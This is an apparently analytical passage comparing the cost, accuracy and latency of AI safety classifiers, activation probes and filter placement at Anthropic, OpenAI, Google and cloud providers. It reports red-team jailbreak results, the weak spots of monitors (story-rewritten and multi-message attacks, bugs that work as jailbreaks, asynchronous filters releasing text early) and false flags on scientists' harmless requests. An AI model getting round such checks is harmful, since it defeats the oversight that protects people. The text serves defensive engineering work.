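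The second classifier can correct the first one's false positives but not its misses, because it receives only the exchanges that the first has flagged. If the first classifier has a recall of 90%, the recall of the whole cascade cannot exceed 90%. If the second then catches 95% of the harmful exchanges it receives, the overall recall is 85.5%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal test data.

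The three systems compare as follows, with the cost of the older pair set at 100:

| System | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Live traffic blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 28 | 8.8 | 0.036% |

The cascade appears to be about as secure as the exchange classifier while using less than a fifth of the compute. The evidence on security is again thin, resting on five serious weaknesses found in 569,000 attempts. The team also replaced four of the eight questions for this round and changed the rewards to favour universal attacks, so the figures are not strictly comparable. The compute figures are relative to Anthropic's older safeguards, not to the compute used to run Claude. Multiplying 28% by the earlier 23.7% overhead would be a mistake,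 because the older pair in this comparison was a different system from the one behind that estimate.

Much of the 5.4-fold reduction in compute relative to the exchange classifier came from changes other than two-stage screening. Cunningham and colleagues also switched the second classifier from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Haiku 4.5 and made the software that runs the classifiers more efficient. With these changes, the second classifier alone used a third as much compute as the old exchange classifier, so adding the first stage reduced compute by a further factor of 1.8.

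The formula predicts a 2.3-fold saving from the cascade, which would have made the total saving 6.9-fold. The difference may come from rounding, since "a third", "10%" and "3x" are all approximate. A first classifier that cost 38% as much as the second, an escalation rate of 12% and a 2.7-fold saving from the update would give 5.4. Running two classifiers may also add some overhead that the formula doesn't include. In either case, if a provider added a similar first stage and updated nothing else, its costs should fall by roughly half, not by a factor of five.

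### Classifiers that reason from a written policy

A trained classifier learns the rules it enforces indirectly, from labelled examples, so changing the rules requires new examples and more training. A reasoning classifier instead receives the written policy along with the content and reasons about how the policy applies before giving a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two such models, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, which anyone can download and run.

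The gpt-oss-safeguard models are public versions of a method OpenAI uses in an internal tool named Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained the tool by giving it policies and content to label and rewarding it when its judgments matched those of human experts. The company can change a policy on a live service faster than it could retrain a classifier. Other developers can change their policies just as quickly by editing a text file. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026) supplied ready-made policies for younger users, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard.

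OpenAI recommends this approach for new or fast-changing harms, for subtle subjects that small classifiers handle badly, and for cases where a developer has too few examples to train on. It is also useful where a good explanation matters more than speed. However, OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the written reasoning can include invented content that does not reflect the policy the model was given.

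The same report gives results for three tests. In the first, each model had to apply several policies to a piece of content at once, and an answer counted as correct only if the model got every policy right. The other two are public moderation benchmarks, scored with F1:

| Model | Several policies at once | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
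| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The scores in the first column look low partly because the test is strict. If it involved five policies and mistakes were independent, a model would need to be right about 88% of the time on each policy to get all five right 52% of the time. The training clearly helped with applying several policies. It raised the 120-billion-parameter model's score from 32.5% to 46.3% and allowed the 20-billion-parameter model to match GPT-5, a much more capable general model. On the two public benchmarks, the 20-billion-parameter model did as well as the larger one, which suggests that a provider may gain little from using the larger one for simpler moderation.

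These figures do not include an ordinary trained classifier. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that training one may be worth the effort for more complex risks. Reasoning mainly saves the time needed to collect examples and retrain.

Other tests suggest that reasoning is not essential for accuracy. *RealGuard* compares safety classifiers on nine benchmarks covering harmful requests, harmful answers and refusals. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, a trained classifier, averaged an F1 of 84.5 in 54 milliseconds when it used its looser definition of harm. The 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning, scored 84.0 and took almost 15 times as long. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a trained classifier with only 0.3 billion parameters that came within 1.4 points of the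 best model in its comparison. In the slowest condition tested, it took 73 milliseconds, compared with 486 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. None of these benchmarks reproduces the persistent, paid attacks in Anthropic's programme. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers resisted jailbreaks better, so a very small model that does well on a benchmark may still defend poorly against determined attackers.

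A relatively small model can also learn to follow policies that users write. *AdaGuard* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter classifier trained to do this. On one benchmark, the classifier was more accurate than GPT-5.2 but caught less of the unsafe content (82%, compared with 94%). On another, GPT-5.2 had the higher F1 score.

### Why reasoning classifiers see only part of the traffic

OpenAI says that gpt-oss-safeguard can take too much time and computing power to run on all of a platform's content. Token counts from Sharma and colleagues give an idea of how much computation a classifier that reasons in writing can add. They tested several alternatives, including two Claude 3.5 Sonnet classifiers that wrote out their reasoning, one about the input and one about the answer. For an average exchange, these wrote 233 and 250 tokens, which together equal 80% of the length of the answer being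 checked.

The classifiers also had to read the input and the answer. Since they were the same size as the guarded model, they would have added between 80% and 103% to its cost, depending on how much writing a token costs relative to reading one. The trained Haiku classifiers, which did not need to write any reasoning, added 23.7%.

OpenAI therefore screens content with a filter that uses less compute before running Safety Reasoner. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers with high recall first identify content on the subject. Safety Reasoner then checks that content against a detailed list of harms, in some cases in the background so that the user doesn't have to wait.

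OpenAI's first classifier escalates traffic on a particular topic, while Anthropic's escalates traffic that shows signs of an attempt to get harmful help. A topic is easier to recognise and harder to disguise as harmless, since well-meaning and malicious questions about a virus are both about biology. The disadvantage is that every question from a virologist goes to the second classifier, which uses more compute. In the formula, e becomes the share of traffic on the topic. That share is small for biology on a general chat service but could be close to 100% for a company that sells software to laboratories.

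OpenAI often starts a new model with stricter policies and more safety reasoning, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks in live use. It says safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. If that total includes the safety reasoning itself, the reasoning adds 19% to the compute used for everything else. This would be closer to Anthropic's 23.7% overhead than the 16% figure first appears.

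The two figures still measure different things. OpenAI's figure is a peak that covers only safety reasoning, and the company doesn't name the launches or say how it measured the total. Safety Reasoner also checks images and videos repeatedly while OpenAI's systems generate them, which may use far more computing power than checking text. Anthropic's figure is a price-based estimate for text classifiers that screen for a single kind of harm.

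*RealGuard* proposes a classifier that reduces the compute needed for reasoning by doing it in activations, feeding the result of each step directly into the next without turning it into words. The 8-billion-parameter version uses fewer than two of these steps on average, while GuardReasoner writes about 269 tokens of reasoning. It reached an average F1 of 84.9 in 57 milliseconds, which is slightly more accurate than GuardReasoner and about 14 times as fast. A separate small model writes an explanation only when someone needs one, which takes another 245 milliseconds.

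## Probes that read the model's own activations

In Anthropic's two-stage cascade, the first classifier accounted for 77% of the compute because it had to process every exchange from scratch, even though the guarded model had already processed the same text. A probe instead computes a harm score from the guarded model's existing activations, so the scoring is the only extra computation.

### From activations to a score

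A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and every layer produces a long list of numbers, the activations. No single number means "weapon" or "harmless", but together they hold a good deal of information about the text so far. A linear probe extracts one piece of that information with a weighted sum. For token t, it computes

z_t = w · a_t + b

Here a_t is the list of activations, w is an equally long list of learned weights, and b is a constant. The dot means that the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts the score z to a probability. A score of 0 becomes 50%, 3 becomes 95%, and −3 becomes 5%.

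Cunningham and colleagues built a probe to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It joins the activations from all of the model's layers into one list. The probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks in their test set, and probes that used fewer layers missed more.

One token can score high by chance, such as the name of a nerve agent in a history essay. The probe therefore smooths its scores. In training, it averages them over 16 tokens. In use, it keeps a running average:

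s_t = α × z_t + (1 − α) × s_(t−1)

The constant α sets how quickly older tokens lose influence on the running average, which is the only number the system needs to store between tokens. Suppose α is 0.1 and the running average is −4. A single token with a score of 6 raises it only to −3, while 16 such tokens in a row raise it to about 4. The system flags the exchange if the running average crosses the threshold.

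### Weighting the training towards confident tokens

The training labels describe whole exchanges, but the probe has to score each token as it appears. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless question about fermentation, and only one goes on to ask about producing a pathogen. The shared opening then appears under both labels, harmful and harmless. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the harmless opening.

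Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each token its own weight in the training loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce:

weight of token t = e^(s_t / τ) / (the sum of e^(s / τ) over all tokens)

Here s is the smoothed score, and τ controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. The team set τ to 1, so a token with a score of 3 counts about 1,100 times as much as a token with a score of −4. In the harmful exchange, the probe is barely penalised for scoring the opening low if it scores the later tokens high. In the harmless exchange, a single mistaken high score dominates the loss, which suits a system in which one flag stops the answer.

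Smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and the two together worked best. They also worked better than the running-maximum loss that Sharma and colleagues used for their output classifier. A running maximum can make training difficult because the probe learns only from the highest-scoring token.

### Checking the arithmetic

A probe does one multiplication and one addition for each activation it reads, so on a model with L layers and d activations per layer it needs 2 × L × d operations per token. Cunningham and colleagues calculate about 377,000 operations per token for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, using 46 layers of 4,096 activations. They compare this with about 8 billion for a separate classifier the size of Gemma 3 4B.

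Gemma 3 27B is larger than that, with 62 layers of 5,376 activations, according to *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025). The figure of 46 layers matches a Hugging Face configuration file for the older Gemma 2 27B, though that model's layers are 4,608 wide. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) supports the figure for the small classifier. It lists 3.88 billion parameters for the 4B model without its image encoder, which gives 7.8 billion operations.

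| | Published estimate | With the correct dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 46 | 62 |
| Activations per layer | 4,096 | 5,376 |
| Probe, operations per token | 376,832 | 666,624 |
| Small classifier, operations per token | 8 billion | 7.8 billion |
| Classifier relative to probe | 21,000 times | 12,000 times |

The correction nearly halves the ratio but does not change the conclusion. The guarded model performs about 54 billion operations per token, so the probe adds roughly 0.001% to its computation.

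Besides doing the probe's arithmetic, the server has to move the activations to the probe and may have to wait for the score. Reflection AI measured the effect on its own language model, Beam, which has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. The probe described in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) has about 350,000 parameters, so by the usual rule it adds about 0.0015% to Beam's arithmetic. The test had 64 simultaneous users, the probe shared one of the model's four GPUs, and the system released each token only after its score had arrived. Output fell by 4.8%, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

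Moving the probe to a fifth GPU cut the loss of output to 0.6%, but output per GPU fell by about 20% because five GPUs were then doing the work of four. A provider could presumably spread the cost of the extra GPU by sharing it among several copies of the model, but the hardware would still cost more than the probe's small amount of arithmetic suggests.

### How a probe compares with a separate classifier

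Before Anthropic built a system around probes, it tested them in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025) and found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the guarded model.

The later probe did better than that suggests when Cunningham and colleagues tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work they had kept out of the training data. With all the classifiers set to the same flag rate, the probe missed fewer attacks than the smaller classifier from the two-stage cascade and nearly matched the larger one, which they had built from Claude Haiku 4.5.

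Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's score stopped more attacks than using either alone. It also stopped more than averaging the scores of the two separate classifiers, which costs more to run. This is probably because the probe makes different mistakes. The probe and the Haiku classifier ranked the attacks less similarly than the two separate classifiers did.

These results come from recorded attacks, and nobody in the test was trying to get past the probe. The team also used the same attacks to choose the best mix of the two scores and to measure how well that mix worked. That probably matters little, since equal weights did almost as well.

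### The production system

Anthropic's production system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, runs the probe on every exchange while the model writes. If the probe's score crosses a threshold, a classifier built from Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe therefore affects the final score as well as selecting exchanges for the second stage. If the probe gives an exchange a score of 4 and the classifier gives it −3, the combined score is 0.85, which corresponds to a probability of harm of about 70%. The classifier's score alone would correspond to about 5%. With a probe score of 2 and the same classifier score, the combined probability would be about 44%.

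From December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the system as a shadow deployment, scoring live traffic in the background. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05%, or about one in 110 of the escalated exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues define the 0.05% as a share of all queries, so it includes any harmful queries that the system correctly caught. Anthropic's summary of the work instead describes it as a refusal rate on harmless queries.

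Paid testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the system. They found one serious weakness, which took 30 hours to discover, and no attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight target questions. The four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested compare as follows:

| System | Model guarded | Computing cost of the safeguards (older pair = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Per million attempts | Live traffic blocked or flagged |
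|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The production system has the lowest rate of serious weaknesses, but one discovery is too few to establish that it is the most secure. If it were only as secure as the two-stage cascade, there would be about an even chance of finding at most one of the two systems' six combined weaknesses in the production system. If it were only as secure as the oldest pair, the chance of finding so few would still be about one in seven. A safer conclusion is that Anthropic removed most of the compute overhead without a visible loss of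 security.

In testing, Cunningham and colleagues also found that bugs in the software around the classifiers could work as jailbreaks, however accurate the classifiers were. They recommend testing the entire system end to end.

### What the 3.5 means

According to the published figures, the production system's safeguards use one eighth as much compute as the two-stage cascade. Replacing the first classifier with a probe reduces compute by 77%, from 27.8 to 6.4. Reducing the share of traffic that reaches the second stage from 10% to 5.5% lowers it further, to 3.5. The Haiku classifier accounts for nearly all of the remaining compute.

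The 3.5, like the other costs in the table, is relative to the older pair of classifiers and not to the cost of running Claude. To convert it, one needs a figure for the same system relative to the model, and Anthropic supplies one: the production system would add roughly 1% to the computing cost of Claude Opus 4 traffic. If 3.5 on the table's scale equals 1% of the model's cost, the other systems convert like this:

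| System | Estimated addition to the cost of running Opus 4 |
|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 29% |
| Exchange classifier | 43% |
| Two-stage cascade | 8% |
| Production system with probe | 1% |

These estimates are rough because "roughly 1%" could mean anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, so the older pair could add between 14% and 43%. The central estimate of 29% is at least close to the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues calculated for a similar pair.

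The percentage also depends on how much the guarded model costs to run. The Haiku classifier costs the same whichever model it checks, so a system that adds 1% to the cost of an expensive model would add about 5% to the cost of a model priced at a fifth as much per token.

### Three block rates that measure different things

The production system uses by far the least compute of the four, but the exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade both blocked less traffic. The production system blocked 0.014 percentage points more traffic than the cascade, or about 140 more requests per million. The probe could explain this difference, but so could different users, since the cascade guarded Opus 4 and the production system guarded Sonnet 4.5.

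Anthropic highlights a larger improvement, an 87% drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%, but those two figures are hard to compare. The 0.38 is the increase in refusals in a small sample tested with chemical weapons classifiers alone. The 0.05% is the flag rate for a month of traffic to a newer model, with classifiers that covered four kinds of weapon. A better baseline is the 0.073% from the older pair's first week of live use, which is also a share of live traffic and covers the same four kinds of weapon. Measured against that, the drop is 32%, though the models and dates still differ.

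### Long prompts and unfamiliar traffic

Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini show that the way a probe combines its scores matters a lot. Kramár and colleagues trained cyberattack probes on activations from one layer in the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash. These probes read only the user's input, while Anthropic's probe also reads the model's answer.

Most of the training prompts were short. For the hardest test, the team hid harmful requests in prompts padded with entire code repositories. The same method produced harmless prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. A probe that averages its scores over a prompt of that length will almost certainly miss a harmful request of 100 tokens, because the request makes up only about 0.01% of the average.

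Taking the highest score in the prompt solves that problem and creates another, because every additional token is another chance of a false alarm. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise. It looks at windows of ten tokens, calculates a weighted average within each, and uses the highest of those averages. The learned weights, a method known as attention, let the most informative tokens in a window count for more. The error rates show how sharply the designs differ:

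| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks spread over several messages missed | Known jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 70.5% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 3.0% |
| Attention probe over the whole prompt | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 2.4% |
| The same attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 3.3% |
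| Selected probe, highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 8.7% |

Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much, and the selected probe got similar results from short training prompts alone. Activations from long prompts take up a lot of memory. On a model with Gemma 3 27B's dimensions, storing one layer's activations for a million tokens takes about 11 gigabytes at two bytes per number, and storing all 62 layers' activations takes about 670 gigabytes.

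The second row of the table resembles Anthropic's design, but its false positive rate of 13.6% is probably a poor guide to how Anthropic's probe performs. Kramár and colleagues had tuned their training software for larger probes, and their linear probe was unusually weak. On a set of public classification tasks, it typically ranked a positive example above a negative one 81% of the time, compared with 94% for an equally simple classifier from earlier research. It also lacked the extra layers and the weighted loss. Cunningham and colleagues cut their test exchanges off at 20,000 tokens when comparing probes and classifiers, so their good results don't show how Anthropic's probe handles prompts 45 times as long.

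Errors caused by changes in attack style proved harder to fix than those caused by changes in length. The selected probe missed twice as many multi-message attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it missed 42% of attacks rewritten as stories, compared with Flash's 21%. Anthropic argues that a model's internal activations are harder for an attacker to manipulate than its output. The results on rewritten attacks suggest that this protection is limited, at least for a probe that sees only the input. The training data may also have been too limited, since it included only 41 multi-message attacks.

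A cascade recovers some of the lost accuracy. Anthropic's system escalates everything above a threshold. Google's uses two thresholds, so the probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and Flash judges the requests in between. Sending about 8% of requests to Flash gave the lowest overall error, but even a cascade that cost about one-fiftieth as much as Flash did slightly better than Flash alone. The error bars overlap widely, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. Google has since put probes of this kind into live versions of Gemini.

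### A test outside Anthropic and Google

Alfano and colleagues' study of Beam, published in November 2026, provides a useful outside comparison of probe designs related to Anthropic's and Google's. All the designs were trained on the same data, but none reproduces either company's system. The study's own probe adds a memory of 128 numbers, which it updates at every token so that earlier messages can affect the current score. OpenAI's activation classifiers, which can pause an answer for a further check, instead use a form of attention that gives older tokens less weight.

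The training labels are also more precise. A language model divided each session into chunks, such as a request, an action or an explanation, and labelled each chunk separately. The probe can then learn that a harmful request is harmful but the refusal that follows it is not.

The team compared the probe with Kimi K3, a general language model from Moonshot AI, which read the text and applied a written policy. It set each monitor's thresholds to flag at most 1% or 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set, and then applied the same thresholds to new data:

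| | Probe, 1% setting | Kimi K3, 1% setting | Probe, 5% setting | Kimi K3, 5% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught | 65.0% | 27.7% | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmful sessions caught | 80.2% | 64.9% | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless test sessions flagged | 1.0% | 1.2% | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Harmless coding sessions from another dataset flagged | 0.09% | 0.00% | 0.56% | 0.03% |

The probe's largest lead over Kimi K3 is in finding the harmful part of a session. The probe had an advantage in this comparison because its training labels and the test labels came from the same process, while Kimi K3 had only the written policy. At the 5% setting, the two were nearly equal at recognising that a session contained harm.

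Kimi K3 raised far fewer false alarms than the probe on unfamiliar material. In a test of single cybersecurity requests at the 1% setting, the probe caught 68% of harmful requests and flagged 2.0% of harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 58% and flagged 0.13%. When harm is rare, the fifteenfold difference in false positives matters more than the ten-point difference in recall. This supports Anthropic and Google's choice to have a probe screen everything and a language model help decide the doubtful cases.

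The study also replayed successful attacks that an automated attacker had made on Beam. The probe cut the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so someone who could test it repeatedly would probably succeed more often. Even without feedback, at least one attack still worked for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviors tested.

Changing what the model is doing when a probe reads it can also improve the probe. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) adds a short instruction to classify the input, then reads the activations. This consistently improved detection of malicious requests, even when the instruction offered only the choices A and B and never mentioned malice. Naming the real criterion helped further at low false positive rates. The added text requires some extra computation, and the study didn't test conversations of several messages or records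 of tool use, where much cyber misuse takes place.

### What ties a probe to its model

A probe's weights apply only to the activations of the model it was trained on. In a new model, the same position in the activation vector can carry different information, so the provider has to train a new probe, set its threshold again and repeat the security tests. A separate classifier reads text, so the provider can use it with the new model without changing it.

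Training a probe costs much less than repeating weeks of human attacks for every new model. Cunningham and colleagues' linear probe stopped improving after about a quarter of their training data, and they could train several versions at once on the same activations. More complex probes may need more data, since Alfano and colleagues' probe was still improving at a million labelled chunks.

The probe also burdens scientists by flagging additional harmless scientific requests, though Cunningham and colleagues don't say how many. The second stage corrects many of these mistakes. But the probe supplies 55% of the final score, so a very high probe score on a virologist's harmless question can outweigh a correct low score from the classifier.

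Only an organisation that runs a model can read its activations. This may be the model's provider or a company that hosts an open model on its own servers. Alfano and colleagues built their probe into vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models, and published instructions for both. A business that uses a model through another company's API receives only text, so it can't add a probe, though it can pay for a separate classifier.

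## Delay: checking before, during or after the answer

The probe on Reflection AI's Beam added about 0.0015% to the model's arithmetic, but the median wait for the first token grew by 97 milliseconds. The delay a check causes depends on how fast it runs and on what the system holds back until the check finishes.

Engineers measure delay in three ways. Time to first token is the wait between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer. Chat users notice this wait most, because they can start reading while the model writes the rest. Total time runs from the request until the last token arrives, and it matters more to software that needs the whole answer before it can act. Tail latency is the wait in the slowest cases, usually reported as the 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of requests finish.

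A cascade can add little delay on average but still delay some requests considerably. Suppose 5.5% of requests, the share that Anthropic's production system escalates, had to wait 800 milliseconds for a second check. The average added delay would be 44 milliseconds, but the added delay at the 99th percentile would be the full 800.

### Four places to put a check

Without checks, a model that produces its first token after 0.4 seconds and then writes 50 tokens a second, for example, finishes a 300-token answer after 6.4 seconds. The table shows how a fast check of 60 milliseconds and a slow one of 800 milliseconds affect these times. In the third row, each batch contains 50 tokens, and the model keeps writing while the check runs.

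| Arrangement | First text (fast / slow check) | Last text (fast / slow check) | Harmful text that can escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the request before the model starts | 0.5 s / 1.2 s | 6.4 s / 7.2 s | The whole answer, if the request looked harmless |
| Check the request while the model starts | 0.4 s / 0.8 s | 6.4 s / 6.4 s | The whole answer, if the request looked harmless |
| Check the answer in batches before release | 1.4 s / 2.2 s | 6.4 s / 7.2 s | Earlier batches that looked harmless on their own |
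| Check the answer after release | 0.4 s / 0.4 s | 6.4 s / 6.4 s | Everything sent before the check finishes |

When the check comes first, the user waits for all of it. In return, the provider spends nothing on generating answers to blocked requests.

Running the check in parallel with the model avoids most of the delay. The system starts both at once and holds the answer until the check finishes, so the user waits for whichever takes longer. The fast check in the example finishes well before the first token is ready, so it adds no delay. The provider wastes computing power on the answers it discards, but only a little when it blocks far fewer than 1% of requests.

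Checking the answer in batches delays the first text because the model has to fill a batch before the check can start. With batches of 10 tokens, the fast check would release the first text after 0.6 seconds instead of 1.4. The slow check takes longer than the 0.2 seconds the model needs to write 10 tokens, so if the system checked one batch at a time, the backlog would grow and the answer would take about 25 seconds. Stopping the model during every check, as in the *SentGuard* test, also lengthens the total time.

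A batch that fails the check never reaches the user, but the harm may become clear only after several batches have been sent to them. Sharma and colleagues' token-by-token classifier had the same problem in about 1.2% of jailbreak attempts.

A check after release may run a few sentences behind the stream or hours later. If it runs just behind, the system can cut off the rest of the answer and have the app delete what is already on the screen, though the user may have read or copied it by then. After a later review, the provider can only take action against the account.

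OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives some idea of how much an answer check adds to a request check. On a set of deliberately difficult cases, its monitoring system had these rates of recall:

| | Requests | Answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

If the overall figure counts harm caught by either check, adding the answer check cut the share of missed biology cases from 12.3% to 5.2%. In cybersecurity, the request check caught very little that the answer check missed, so its main benefit would be stopping harmful requests sooner.

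### The choice on Azure and Amazon Bedrock

Microsoft and Amazon let business customers choose whether to check text before or after its release. By default, Azure holds each chunk of an answer until it has passed the filters. Microsoft's *Content streaming* recommends this mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries and for apps that can't remove text after showing it.

Azure's alternative, the "Asynchronous Filter", sends text to the user immediately while the filters are still checking it. Microsoft guarantees a filter signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, which is roughly 250 tokens, or five seconds of output at 50 tokens a second. Most of the 300-token answer in the example could therefore reach the user before the filter stopped it.

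AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a similar choice between synchronous and asynchronous modes on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. The synchronous mode, which is the default, scans one or more chunks of the response before sending them. This adds some delay but improves accuracy.

When Microsoft announced its asynchronous filter in November 2023, it limited the filter to customers it had approved to modify their filters and warned that faster streaming could reduce safety. Developers have a strong incentive to use it despite that risk. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for programmers, describes answers from Azure as slow and arriving "in big chunks", and passes on users' suggestion to switch to the asynchronous filter.

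### Pausing a suspicious answer

OpenAI tried to delay only suspicious answers in GPT-5.6, released in July 2026. Of the model's three versions, Sol is the most capable, Terra costs less and Luna is the fastest. Like Astra, Sol and Terra use activation classifiers that pause a suspicious answer while a separate check determines whether it may continue. Conversations that raise concern also go to the safety reasoner, a model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard.

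Because of the pause, a false alarm from the activation classifiers delays the user's answer instead of ending it. OpenAI can therefore make these classifiers more sensitive than it could if each flag ended the conversation. The later checks still make mistakes, so they stop some harmless answers.

In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user sees a notice during the check: "This request requires additional safety checks, which can take extra time." Requests through the API slow down as well. If the answer passes, it continues; otherwise the user sees "This content can't be shown". OpenAI doesn't say how long the wait typically is.

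The notice may also include an option to retry with Luna, which is faster but handles complex requests less well. Luna doesn't use the pause, though OpenAI still scans its conversations with the topic classifier and the safety reasoner. The user has to choose to switch, and the retry takes extra time and may produce a worse answer.

If OpenAI's systems identify many of an account's recent cybersecurity or biology requests as potentially risky, the extra checks may also run temporarily on every request the account makes to Sol or Terra, whatever the subject. A researcher who asked about viruses one day could then wait longer for help with a travel budget the next. The checks can carry over between Codex and ChatGPT, and further risky requests make them last longer. Reporting a mistake with the thumbs-down button doesn't remove them.

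Repeated flags raise the odds that an account's next request is harmful, so a check that would be wasteful on ordinary traffic may be worthwhile for that account. But an account-level rule could treat clustered false positives, like those of the biology users in the earlier example, as persistent misuse. OpenAI says the notice alone does not mean it has found a violation, but the user still has to wait.

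### How long the checks take

Published timings cover several kinds of check. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, compared a probe with separate classifier models. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, tested GuardChain, a three-stage cascade that runs mostly on CPUs. It applies simple text rules first, then a classifier based on word and character patterns. Only prompts that are still doubtful go to a 130-million-parameter language model on a GPU.

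*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) uses an embedding filter. A 33-million-parameter model converts the prompt into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, and a simple classifier scores them. The table shows its results alongside the timings from *RealGuard*, whose classifier reasons in activations.

| Check | Hardware and set-up | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on a model of 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, sharing its computation | Laptop GPU (RTX 3070 Mobile) | 4 ms |
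| The same probe, with a separate run of the model | Laptop GPU (RTX 3070 Mobile) | 26 ms |
| WildGuard, 7 billion parameters | Desktop GPU (RTX 3090) | 50 ms |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | Desktop GPU (RTX 3090) | 74 ms |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | Desktop GPU (RTX 3090) | 90 ms |
| GuardChain | 32-core server and A100 GPU, one prompt at a time | 33 ms on average |
| Embedding filter | Tesla T4 GPU, one prompt at a time | 41 ms median, 326 ms at the 99th percentile |
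| RealGuard, 8 billion | Unnamed GPU, batches of eight | 57 ms |
| GuardReasoner, 8 billion, writing out its reasoning | Unnamed GPU, batches of eight | 792 ms |

The probe's 4 milliseconds covers only reading and scoring activations that the guarded model has already computed. If the activations must be computed for the probe, it takes 26 milliseconds. Its latency is only loosely comparable with that of separate classifiers, because the probe ran on a slower GPU but with much smaller models. At a 1% false positive rate, the probe caught 80% of harmful prompts, compared with 99.6% for WildGuard, 93% for Llama Guard 3 and 30% for ShieldGemma, the slowest classifier.

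GuardChain sent 1.9% of familiar kinds of prompt to the GPU. This saves GPU capacity but not time, since the small language model alone took 24 milliseconds. The small model alone was also more accurate, with an F1 score of 0.960 compared with 0.911 for the cascade. The cascade did much worse on attacks from unfamiliar sources. Its CPU classifier confidently labelled 72% of them harmless, so they never reached the GPU.

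Writing out the reasoning is slow even for a small classifier. A 1-billion-parameter version of GuardReasoner took 425 milliseconds, more than seven times as long as the 8-billion-parameter RealGuard. ThinkGuard, another 8-billion-parameter classifier, avoids most of this delay by giving its verdict first, after 38 milliseconds. Its explanation takes another 1,453 milliseconds, but the user doesn't have to wait for that. However, because the reasoning comes after the verdict, it can't improve the verdict.

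### From the laboratory to a busy service

A classifier's measured delay can vary between laboratories, enough to change which of two classifiers is faster. In the *RealGuard* tests, Llama Guard 3 took 29 milliseconds and WildGuard took 74. In Llorente-Saguer's tests, Llama Guard 3 took 74 milliseconds and WildGuard took 50. The hardware differed, and the amount of text each classifier had to write may have differed too.

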